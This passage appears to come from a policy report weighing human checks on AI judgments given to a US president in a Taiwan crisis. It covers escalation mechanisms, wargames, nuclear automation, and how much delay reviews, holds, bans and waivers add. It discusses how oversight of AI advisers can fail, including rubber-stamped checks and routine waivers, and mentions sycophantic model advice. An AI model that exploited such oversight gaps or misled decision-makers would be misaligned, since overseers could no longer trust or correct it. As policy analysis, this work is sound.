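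Chinese statements on oversight are quite different from what the memorandum suggests. Lim searched the PLA Daily for articles that explicitly leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share that did this grew from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. The American and Chinese presidents also agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

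Lim treats these keyword counts from an official newspaper as evidence of what the institution has publicly committed to, not of what officers believe or do. Other Chinese military writing is less cautious. Sizov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the army's engineering university, wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu was writing about the battlefield, where American officers make similar proposals.

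The charge that China disregards human oversight remains unproven, and its military's public statements contradict it. But the Chinese position is much weaker than the example rule. If Xi read a model's unchecked judgment that Washington was bluffing and then personally ordered an attack, a human commander would have made the final decision, as the PLA Daily requires. The published statements don't require anyone to check the advice first.

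### Three games

Whether China's conduct should affect an American limit depends on what each government gains and loses. Game theorists show this with simple two-player games. Suppose each government either adopts a limit or doesn't, and ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table gives the American ranking. China's is the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Harmony game |
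|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the United States limits | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only China limits | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither limits | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does best when it alone has no limit. If China accepts a limit, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by refusing one and 3 by accepting. If China refuses, the United States gets 2 by refusing and 1 by accepting. China reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 although both could have had 3. People who say a limit gives China an advantage usually have something like this in mind.

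The assurance game differs because each government prefers mutual limits to every other outcome, even being the only one without a limit. The danger is in limiting alone, so each will limit if it expects the other to and refuse otherwise.

In the harmony game, unchecked AI advice does so much harm to the government using it that limiting AI is best whatever the rival does. If China limits AI, the United States gets 4 by limiting and 2 by refusing. If China refuses, the United States gets 3 by limiting and 1 by refusing. Each government still prefers the other to limit AI, since a misreading in Beijing could start a war that Washington doesn't want.

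The White House's charge about Chinese oversight could therefore change the right decision only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, Washington should refuse a one-sided limit even if China is careful, and in a harmony game it should accept one even if China is reckless.

In an assurance game, the trust a country needs before limiting its AI depends on how much it loses if its rival doesn't limit too. If the ranks are real amounts and *q* is the chance that China limits, then limiting is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to the United States and refusing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so the United States should limit if *q* is above one half. If limiting alone is only slightly worse than neither country limiting, say 1.8 instead of 1, a chance above one in six is enough. The United States therefore needs much less trust to adopt a safeguard that would put it at a small disadvantage than a ban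 that would put it at a large one.

### Which game fits which limit

A rule that an officer must approve every interception comes closest to creating a prisoner's dilemma. Seconds matter in missile defence, and a navy without the rule would have an advantage over one with it. The fear of hyperwar is most convincing here, but the rule limits weapons, not advice to leaders.

A promise to wait a day before acting on an AI estimate of the other side's intentions looks more like an assurance game. Both governments would probably prefer a slower crisis, but a government that waited alone might lose a small island in the meantime. The Chinese experts' fear of uncontrollable escalation suggests that some people in Beijing would rank the outcomes this way, though it is unknown whether Xi would.

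In a long blockade, the example rule probably creates a harmony game, because the check takes little time and models' advice on such questions is inconsistent enough to harm the people who rely on it. The PLA Daily's warning about sycophancy concerns the same kind of harm. In a missile warning, the rule could remove the AI's judgment altogether. That may create a prisoner's dilemma if such judgments are reliable. If they are unreliable, the president is better off without them, whether or not China's leaders use AI.

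The effect of a 60-day test for new models is harder to judge. The test would use up two months of a lead that may be only three or four months, which matters if the new model is much better and the staff is ready to use it. If the staff isn't ready, the test can run while they prepare and may cause no delay.

The two governments may also differ in how much they gain from unchecked AI advice. Xi trusts his officers less than a U.S. president trusts the National Security Council staff, so he may gain more from such advice and therefore refuse the example rule. The United States should still keep the rule if the same advice misleads Washington more often than it helps.

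## Weighing how limits on AI advice affect the risk of war

A limit that puts the United States slightly behind China may still be worth adopting if it makes war less likely. Supporters usually believe a limit would do so, but AI could contribute to a war in several ways, and a rule about what reaches the president's advisers addresses only some of them.

In a 2023 brief on military decision advantage, CSET describes three ways an AI failure could make a crisis worse. Accidental escalation begins with an event that no leader ordered. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders act on bad information and provoke a reaction they did not expect. Deliberate escalation happens when leaders discover that someone has compromised an AI system they depend on and choose to fight before they lose more.

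### Accidents that spread

Suppose that on the sixth day of a blockade of Taiwan, American cyber operators corrupt the software that the Chinese fleet uses to tell freighters from warships, hoping to let some food through. A missile battery on the mainland uses the same software, which now labels a Japanese freighter as a destroyer. The battery's crew fires on it, though neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to sink a freighter.

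Such accidents can happen without an attack on anyone's software. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a missile-defence system that mistakes glare for a series of launches and fires its interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

The example rule would prevent neither accident, because neither begins with advice to a president. The rule could matter an hour later, if the president's advisers received a model's assessment that Beijing had decided to start killing civilians. An analyst who looked for evidence of that decision would find none. Payne built the same problem into his simulations. When an accident made a player's action more violent, only that player was told it was an accident. Preventing the accidents themselves would require limits on weapons and cyber operations, and CSET recommends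 restraint in attacks on AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant.

### Bad information that misleads leaders

CSET traces inadvertent escalation to AI systems that are insecure, poorly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem. Suppose 40 civilian ferries gather in Chinese ports opposite Taiwan. The president's advisers receive a model's forecast that Beijing will probably land troops within three days, but the ferries are there for safety inspections before the New Year holiday. The president sends bombers to Guam as a precaution, and Chinese leaders take this as preparation for a strike and put their missile forces on alert. Both governments have acted deliberately, and fairly sensibly given what they believed.

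This worry predates today's language models. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a working group convened by RAND, an American research institute, whose members feared that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information.

The example rule is most useful in this case. An analyst would ask which reports connected the ferries with a landing, and might find the inspection notices. But the check could fail if Chinese intelligence had planted a forged cable about an invasion, because the model's judgment would match its source and the analyst might approve it. CSET would go further than the example rule and leave people to interpret an adversary's intent.

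### Discovering a compromised system

Suppose that on the ninth day of the blockade, technicians find foreign code in the software that plans American air and naval operations. They cannot tell how long it has been there, or whether the intruder has also reached the network used to communicate with submarines. The intruder may only have been spying, but a commander warns the president that the plan for breaking the blockade may not work next week and asks to carry it out tonight.

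This is a new form of Schelling's danger, because the fear of losing the ability to fight makes waiting look reckless. The best available test is fairly reassuring. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a 580-player wargame on whether uncertainty about technology leads to pre-emption or restraint. Fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to pre-empt. But the game concerned nuclear stability, and players who would not start a nuclear war might still approve the commander's request.

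The example rule has little effect on this kind of escalation. It would help slightly if the compromised system were the AI adviser, because analysts would know which of its judgments rested on sound sources and could tell the president which to keep.

Leaders may also fear for their weapons even when nobody has broken into anything. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains how drones and fast image analysis might track mobile missile launchers, and how sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines. A government that expected to lose its nuclear forces this way would feel pressure to use them first. Horowitz doubts that tracking will become good enough, since a launcher can move between the sighting and the strike, and the ocean is still hard to search. Either way, a limit on AI advice would not restrict the drones and sensors.

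### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes the most frequently cited game about AI and escalation. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, explains the design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions that fast.

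The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, recounts the game's moves. China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, while China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American players.

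When that blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated by firing missiles at both fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

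RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The Americans could not work out what the lone destroyer was for, and China may have thought that sinking unmanned craft carried little risk. People then decided to sink the submarine. The example rule would not have made the destroyer's purpose clearer, because a Chinese system gave the order and the rule applies only to American briefings.

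Opponents of limits on AI can also cite the game, because China kept the initiative throughout. It mostly let machines make decisions and exposed people to attack. Japan and the United States mostly did the opposite, which RAND considers less likely to escalate.

One game provides very little evidence of how often such crises would escalate. By the usual 5 per cent standard, one escalation rules out only a true chance of escalation below one in 20. RAND also had no matching game without AI, so the same players might have fired missiles at each other anyway. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games.

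### How AI might keep the peace

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. People who want humans in control cite this incident because a person overruled a machine, but a better machine might not have raised the alarm.

Horowitz thinks that software which recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think carefully. But developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks, because there is no large set of real ones, and an officer in Petrov's position who trusted the system might not question it. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. The example rule does not restrict launch detection either way.

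A more direct objection to the example rule is that AI may correct a leader's misreading of an adversary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing to build more powerful AI but accept that such systems might be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that lead governments to miscalculate. They also warn that AI may overlook things people grasp intuitively and that adversaries can manipulate it.

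In the ferry example, the human advisers might be convinced that an invasion is coming, while the model might detect that the same ferries gather in the same ports every January. The example rule would hold back that reassuring judgment too. Exempting reassuring judgments would be a mistake, because Israel's error in 1973 was a reassuring judgment. An analyst with limited time should probably start with whichever judgment would change the president's decision.

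Finally, a state that is visibly slow to decide may tempt a rival to attack quickly. Deterrence depends partly on the attacker expecting a response before it has consolidated its gains. If Chinese planners believed that Washington would spend a week checking briefing papers, they might be more willing to seize an island such as Pratas. An hour of checking would matter less, because American ships take days to arrive and can sail before the checking is done. But a government known to act on unchecked machine judgments might make its rival more nervous and more inclined to strike first.

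### Whether automated threats are more credible

Another argument is that a state gains by giving up human control. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. By the same logic, a threat of nuclear war may be more believable if a computer will carry it out.

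Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed his orders. In the first two studies each participant read one version, while members of Parliament read both, in random order. The second and third studies dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which made the versions less starkly different.

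| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

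Oddly, the politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the automated threat may have given them a better excuse for backing down.

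The results give some support to the suspicion that restraint weakens a state's bargaining power. But a real government could seldom be as sure as these participants were that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system, because it could lead to an unintended nuclear war. The United States has already largely given up this kind of leverage. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the US defence law for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

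The credibility of automated threats is a poor argument against limiting AI advice. These threats are credible because they remove the president's choice. The example rule affects only what the president's advisers read before the president chooses, so a president who follows it can still make any threat that was possible without it.

### What the example rule changes

The example rule affects mainly two of these mechanisms, and they pull in opposite directions.

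| Mechanism | In a long blockade | In a missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| An AI accident starts the shooting | Cannot prevent it, but may stop a false explanation of it | Cannot prevent it |
| A false judgment of intentions misleads leaders | Makes this less likely | Makes this less likely, mostly by withholding the judgment |
| Leaders discover a compromised system | Helps slightly if the system is the AI adviser | Almost no effect |
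| AI tracks a rival's nuclear forces | No effect | No effect |
| Faster detection gives leaders more time | No effect | No effect |
| AI corrects a leader's misreading | Delays the correction by hours | Probably loses the correction |
| Slowness tempts a rival to attack | Very little effect | Very little effect |
| Automation makes a nuclear threat credible | No effect | No effect |

In a blockade, the rule probably makes war less likely. A false alarm about a landing could start a chain of military alerts that is hard to reverse, whereas a correct reassurance is usually still useful a few hours later. The exception is a decision with a short deadline, such as how to respond to a fake video that has prompted Congress to demand action.

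During a missile warning, the example rule works almost like a ban on AI judgments of intentions. An AI could still say, as Petrov did, that the sensor has probably malfunctioned, because that is a statement about equipment. But the rule would hold back both "Beijing has no reason to attack now", which might persuade a president to wait, and "this is the start of an all-out attack", which might persuade a president to launch. Whether the rule makes nuclear war more or less likely depends on how often each kind of judgment would be wrong and which ones presidents would believe.

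### Comparing a rare disaster with a likely loss

The earlier comparison of *r* × *G* with *D* counted every crisis that ended badly as equally bad. That is too simple when one bad ending is the loss of a small island and another is a nuclear war. Let *d* be the amount by which a limit lowers the chance of a very large war, and *L* the harm such a war would do. Let *q* be the chance that the limit causes a smaller military loss, and *S* the harm of that loss. On these terms the limit is worth having if

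*d* × *L* > *q* × *S*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people, which is a reasonable figure for *L*. Suppose the limit also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a setback that kills 2,000 people. The expected loss is 200 lives, so the limit breaks even if it lowers the chance of the large war by two in a million. It is clearly worthwhile if it lowers that chance by one in 100,000, which saves 1,000 lives on average, but not if it lowers it by only one in a million, which saves 100.

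Nobody can tell those two cases apart. Brookings notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, let alone a small change in it. History is little help, because even a record of 30 similar nuclear crises without a nuclear war would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of war of almost one in ten per crisis. Showing that the chance was below two in a million would take about 1.5 million crises without a nuclear war.

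The comparison also depends on what people value. Counting only deaths leaves out the freedom of the people on a captured island and the trust of allies. Someone who considered the setback as bad as 200,000 deaths would want the limit to lower the chance of a large war by at least two in 10,000.

A harder problem is that *d* may be negative. Suppose that in one crisis out of 50,000, the analyst's check stops a misreading that would have led to the large war, and that in one out of 100,000, it delays a correction that would have prevented such a war. The limit then saves 1,000 lives per crisis on average. If the two figures are reversed, it causes 1,000 more deaths per crisis. Multiplying by 100 million makes either difference look decisive, so advocates on both sides can appeal to the size of the disaster, but that appeal has little value without some evidence about which error is more common.

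Randomised trials with teams of advisers could supply that evidence. If the check prevents many more false judgments than it delays true ones, *d* is probably positive, though its size remains unknown. A limit with almost no drawbacks then needs only a tiny benefit to be worthwhile. In a long blockade, the example rule may well meet that standard, because the check usually takes an analyst only an afternoon.

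For missile warnings, the effect of limiting AI advice on the risk of war may change as models improve. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and too little once it has improved. As long as advisers overrate a model's judgments of an adversary's intentions, withholding those judgments probably makes a mistaken launch less likely. If the judgments became reliable but advisers were still wary of them, withholding them could deprive a president of the best reason to wait.

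## Sorting safeguards by the time they add

A two-hour check may not delay a decision at all if an analyst can finish it while the president's advisers are already waiting for a report from the navy. To judge a complaint about delay, an official therefore has to find out which steps of the decision must wait for the check.

### Finding the delay

Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed a method for this in the late 1950s to schedule building and repair work at chemical plants. They listed every job and the earlier jobs it depended on, then found the chain of dependent jobs that took the longest. This chain, called the critical path, sets how long the whole project takes, so a delay to any job on it delays the project. A job off the path has slack, the amount of time it can slip before it delays the project.

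For advice to a president, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the steps of the decision, how long each takes and which earlier steps it needs.
2. Add up every chain of steps. The longest is the critical path.
3. Place the safeguard by asking what must finish before it can start, and what cannot start until it finishes.
4. Work out the new total and compare it with the time available.

If a check takes *k* hours and the step it applies to has *f* hours of slack, the check delays the decision by

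*max(0, k − f)*

which means *k* − *f* or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose the advisers need two things before they can discuss a convoy: a briefing paper that takes 4.5 hours and a list of available ships that takes two. The ship list has 2.5 hours of slack. Spending an hour checking it costs no time, and spending three hours costs half an hour. A check on the briefing paper costs its full length, because the paper has no slack.

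A safeguard makes a decision late only if the total time, with the safeguard included, exceeds the time available. A smaller delay still takes time that the advisers might have spent thinking, but that is a much weaker objection.

### The example rule in a blockade

In the hypothetical AI-assisted cycle for a blockade, no steps overlap, so the critical path is the full 6.5 hours. That includes half an hour for drafting options and two hours for the advisers' meeting. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check the model's judgments about Chinese intentions against the sources.

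If the staff wait for the analyst's check before drafting options, the cycle takes 8.5 hours. But the example rule doesn't require them to wait, because it only stops unchecked judgments from reaching the president's advisers. If they draft options during the check, analysis ends at hour 4, drafting at hour 4.5, the check at hour 6 and the meeting at hour 8.

| Arrangement | Hours to a decision |
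|---|---|
| No AI | 14 |
| AI without a check | 6.5 |
| AI, with the check during option drafting | 8 |
| AI, with the check before option drafting | 8.5 |

Either way, the staff decides at least 5.5 hours sooner than it would without AI. If the check runs during drafting, AI saves time unless the analyst takes eight hours or more.

Running the check alongside the drafting saves only half an hour because AI has made the drafting so short. If people still drafted the options by hand in three hours, the cycle would take nine hours with or without the check. Faster AI can therefore increase the delay a safeguard adds, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

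If the two steps overlap and the analyst deletes a judgment on which the options depend, the staff has to draft the options again, and the cycle takes 8.5 hours after all. If this happened one time in five, the average would be 8.1 hours.

The government could reduce the delay further by assigning two analysts. If they could split the work evenly, the check would take one hour and the whole cycle would take seven hours. Alternatively, the advisers could start their meeting at hour 4.5 and discuss ships, supplies and allies first. The checked judgments would arrive at hour 6, and the meeting could still end at hour 6.5. This would remove the delay but leave only half an hour to discuss what Beijing wants, which may be the hardest question on the agenda.

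If the check runs during drafting, the rule makes the decision late only if the deadline falls between 6.5 and 8 hours after work begins. With more than 8 hours, the staff can finish on time despite the check, and with less than 6.5 it would be late even without the check unless it shortened another step. Few decisions in a long blockade are likely to have deadlines in that 90-minute range.

### With ten minutes to decide

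When the president has ten minutes to decide, an analyst cannot finish a two-hour check, so the example rule amounts to a ban on AI judgments of intentions. Rushing the check would not help much. In five minutes, an analyst could perhaps confirm that a source exists, but not that it supports the judgment or is genuine.

Doing some of the checking beforehand would be better. Every morning, a named analyst could check a model's assessment of whether Beijing has any reason to attack. If a missile warning arrived that afternoon, the advisers could read the assessment immediately, and the example rule would allow it. The assessment would miss anything that had happened since the morning, which might include whatever provoked an attack. But the president would still have something better than an unchecked guess or nothing.

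### What Congress and researchers have proposed

Most current American proposals concern targeting, but officials can sort them the same way. Many appear in CSET's brief on decision support, Rosen and Anderson-Samways' memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and 2026 congressional bills.

The most important bill is the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not passed by 8 December. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 to send its version to the full Senate (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages on 8 December, and the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). But the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. Congress has passed a defence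 bill every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

The Senate rules discussed here come from the June draft, and anyone relying on them should first compare them with the December text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also includes the yearly act for the intelligence agencies, according to the bill's contents list. A rule like the example might fit better there than among rules for the Pentagon, since it would have to bind the CIA.

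| Group | Examples | Delay in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Testing, training, rules on suitable questions | None |
| Parallel checks | A second model, automatic links to sources | None, unless the check outlasts the other work or finds a problem |
| Holds | Review, sign-off, a waiting period | Up to the full length of the check |
| Bans | No AI for a particular use | The time AI would have saved |

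### Preparation

Preparation happens before a crisis, so it adds no time to decisions made during one. CSET recommends that people who use decision support in lethal operations pass examinations and that units regularly renew their certification. It also recommends that units have a responsible-AI officer to record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the armed services already record accidents. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

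Some of this work could even shorten a later check, because an analyst who has seen many of a model's mistakes knows where to look first.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to test decision-support systems in realistic simulations, including ones with time pressure and a risk of escalation. They also want legal reviews of the systems as a "means or method of warfare". Lawyers can review a system before anyone uses it, so this review need not delay a strike. Checking whether a particular strike is lawful is a separate step that may well delay it.

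Staffs can also decide in peacetime which questions suit an AI adviser. Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for predictions of human behaviour, citing research showing that few tactical or operational models based on anything other than physics have ever been adequately validated. Models can also do badly at familiar tasks in new places. For example, one trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may struggle in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

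Under such a policy, a staff might let a model count ships and estimate Taiwan's fuel stocks without special permission, but require a check on any forecast of what Xi will do. A crisis, however, raises questions nobody thought to list. If an official has to ask a committee whether a new question is suitable for the model, the rule delays the decision, so someone on duty should have the authority to rule on it at once.

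### Parallel checks

Two checks on a model's memo might take only seconds. A second model could look for unsupported claims while the staff drafts options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways don't propose exactly this, but they want research into automated ways of detecting misbehaviour. Software could also attach the relevant report to each sentence, so that any sentence without a source would stand out.

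A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model makes 100 judgments, ten of them false, and the second catches 80 per cent of the false judgments that it would not have made itself. If the two models share no mistakes, two false judgments get through. If they share half of them, six do. Companies often train models on similar material, and sometimes on other models' answers, so six is probably closer to the truth than two. Source links show only that a report exists. The report may be false, or may not support the sentence that cites it.

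A parallel check adds no time until it finds a problem. If the two models disagree about Beijing's intentions, somebody has to decide which is right. If they disagree in a quarter of cases and an analyst needs an hour to resolve each disagreement while the advisers wait, the average delay is 15 minutes. The staff should plan for the full hour, though, because that is the delay in the cases that matter.

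Many of the controls in the Senate draft also run in parallel. According to Liang, systems would have to record how they selected targets and let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) adds that operators would have to be able to detect unintended behaviour. An officer who can stop a weapon doesn't have to pause it before every shot, so these requirements need not slow the weapon down.

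The ability to stop a system is less useful for an AI adviser. Once the president has read a model's warning that China is about to invade, switching off the model won't undo the warning's effect. Records would still help, because an analyst could use them to find out why the model produced the warning.

### Holds

A hold delays a decision until someone finishes a check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. There is time for this when the target is a bunker on a 72-hour cycle. For a mobile launcher, four five-minute reviews would take 20 minutes, and the launcher might be gone by then. A staff could keep the most useful review as a hold, probably the last one before the strike, and do the others in parallel.

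They also want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement involving these systems. Naming that person adds no time if the duty roster already identifies them, but waiting for their signature may add a lot, especially if only one officer can sign and that officer is unavailable.

A House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the requirement would last five years and exempt missile defence. The delay would depend on the source. It may be minutes if a photograph already exists, or hours if a plane has to take a new one.

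The missile-defence exemption makes sense because a crew with 15 seconds has no time to verify anything. Missile warnings are also harder to check when time is short, but exempting them from the example rule for that reason would be a mistake, because the harm a check would prevent may be much greater. An unnecessary interception usually wastes an interceptor, though it can kill people if the target is an airliner. A false judgment that Beijing has begun an all-out attack could lead a president to launch nuclear weapons.

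The Coons–Reed bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). In principle this is better than a fixed five-year term, which would end whether or not the systems had improved, but it requires someone to measure reliability. To be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one judgment in 100, testers would need about 300 scored judgments without a serious error. Researchers could probably collect that many by having a model forecast ordinary Chinese military and diplomatic moves and checking the outcomes, but a model that did well on those forecasts could still fail in a crisis.

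A waiting period is the simplest hold. Adding analysts can shorten a review but not a required one-day wait, so such a wait is suitable only where a day is certainly available or where both governments have agreed to it.

### Bans

A ban can add time even though it adds no check, because people have to do the work the AI would have done. Banning AI from every step of the invented cycle would bring back the full 14 hours. Banning only AI judgments of intentions would probably add much less time, since the model could still search the cables and draft the options while analysts wrote the estimate.

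Some bans add no time to a president's decisions. The Senate draft's ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is one, because American policy already leaves that decision to the president. Its ban on using AI to track or profile people in the United States also would not slow down a decision about a blockade.

Other bans are in effect conditions on how AI is used. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as banning lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This allows AI-assisted force as long as a person exercises enough judgment. That judgment could add a few seconds or several hours, depending on what officials consider appropriate. Anyone who criticizes the provision for slowing American forces, or praises it for keeping humans in control, needs to specify what the person would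 have to do.

### Delayed fielding, staff and money

Safeguards completed before a crisis add no time during it, but they may delay the use of a better model. If each of the eight suppliers approved for the Pentagon's most classified networks released a new model every four months, testers would receive 24 a year. A team that tested one model at a time and spent 60 days on each would finish six, leaving 18 untested at the end of the year. The Pentagon would need four such teams to keep up. A shortage of testers can thus make a 60-day test seem to take much longer and give officials a reason to skip it.

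The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for showing that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The defence bill can't prevent the cut by itself, because it sets policy and doesn't provide money.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which oversees the department's use of AI, is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published on 14 October 2026. The division had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February. As of April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible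 AI. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials told the auditors that other priorities had got in the way.

These figures are several months old, and the division may have hired people since. It also doesn't do all the work itself. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the plan, with guidance from the central office. But the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, or 126 for each person in the division, and three people could hardly give that many systems more than a superficial look.

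The staffing shortage is bad for the speed of adoption as well as for safety. The Pentagon's plan treats responsible AI partly as a way to speed up adoption, since people are quicker to use systems they trust. GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs and decide how often the council should meet. Officials who want faster adoption have as much reason to support those recommendations as those who worry about accidents.

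The main drawback of the example rule would be its need for skilled people. Keeping two analysts on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each. At an assumed $250,000 per person, they would cost $2.25 million a year, a tiny fraction of a $1.15 trillion defence bill. But the government has a limited number of analysts who know Chinese politics well and have the right clearances, and assigning nine of them to read a model's memos would take them away from studying China directly. The government might reduce this loss by training more analysts, or by having them do other work until a memo arrived.

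Some proposals would give part of the work to companies. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reports that companies file in peacetime wouldn't slow a decision in a crisis, though government staff would have to read them.

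### When a check exists only on paper

Officials can put a safeguard in the right category and still misjudge its drawbacks or benefits. For example, a check may become a formality, as can happen when reviewers have too many targets. An analyst with two hours to review 12 judgments can spend ten minutes on each. If the model produces 60, the analyst has only two minutes for each, though the schedule still shows a two-hour review.

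Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect people to check less when a fast-moving system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation. They also worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's expectations. An analyst who already believes that an invasion is coming may quickly approve a model's forecast of one. Analysts who defer to a model for years may also lose the ability to make the judgment themselves, and then even two hours of review would achieve little.

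The government could limit the number of judgments per memo, so that analysts didn't have less time for each one in a busy week. It could also put false judgments into memos during exercises and count how many the analysts caught. Counting how often analysts reject judgments is less informative, because a fall from 15 per cent to 1 per cent could mean either that the model has improved or that the analysts have stopped checking them.

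### When waivers become routine

Most safeguards need some provision for emergencies, but officials may use it so often that the safeguard has no effect. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a formal constraint on further space shuttle launches after engineers found damage to the seals in a shuttle's booster. The manager of the booster project waived the constraint for every later flight, and each successful flight made the next waiver seem more reasonable. On one of those flights, in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

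The same could easily happen with AI advice. A false judgment of Chinese intentions will seldom start a war, so officials could skip the check many times and see no harm. The Pentagon's board for removing barriers adds to the risk. It meets monthly, so it is more likely to waive a requirement in advance and for a long period than to grant an exception for a single urgent decision.

A better waiver would apply to one decision and expire when that decision was made. The official who granted it would sign it, and an analyst would still check the judgment afterwards, even if the president had already acted. If the check found an error, the advisers might be able to correct course, and the next official would know what could go wrong without the check. If officials needed waivers every week, they should probably change the rule or hire more analysts.

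### When the same people do both jobs

The eight-hour version of the example rule assumes one person checks the model's judgments while others draft options. But a small staff may have only one expert on China's leaders. If the people drafting options need that expert too, they have to wait until the check is over, and the cycle takes 8.5 hours. If the expert must also brief the navy for an hour before doing either job, the cycle takes 9.5 hours.

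A queue makes the delay much longer. If a new memo arrives every 90 minutes and the only analyst needs two hours to check each one, every memo waits half an hour longer than the one before. The tenth waits 4.5 hours before its check begins, even if the analyst works without a break. With two analysts, no memo would wait.

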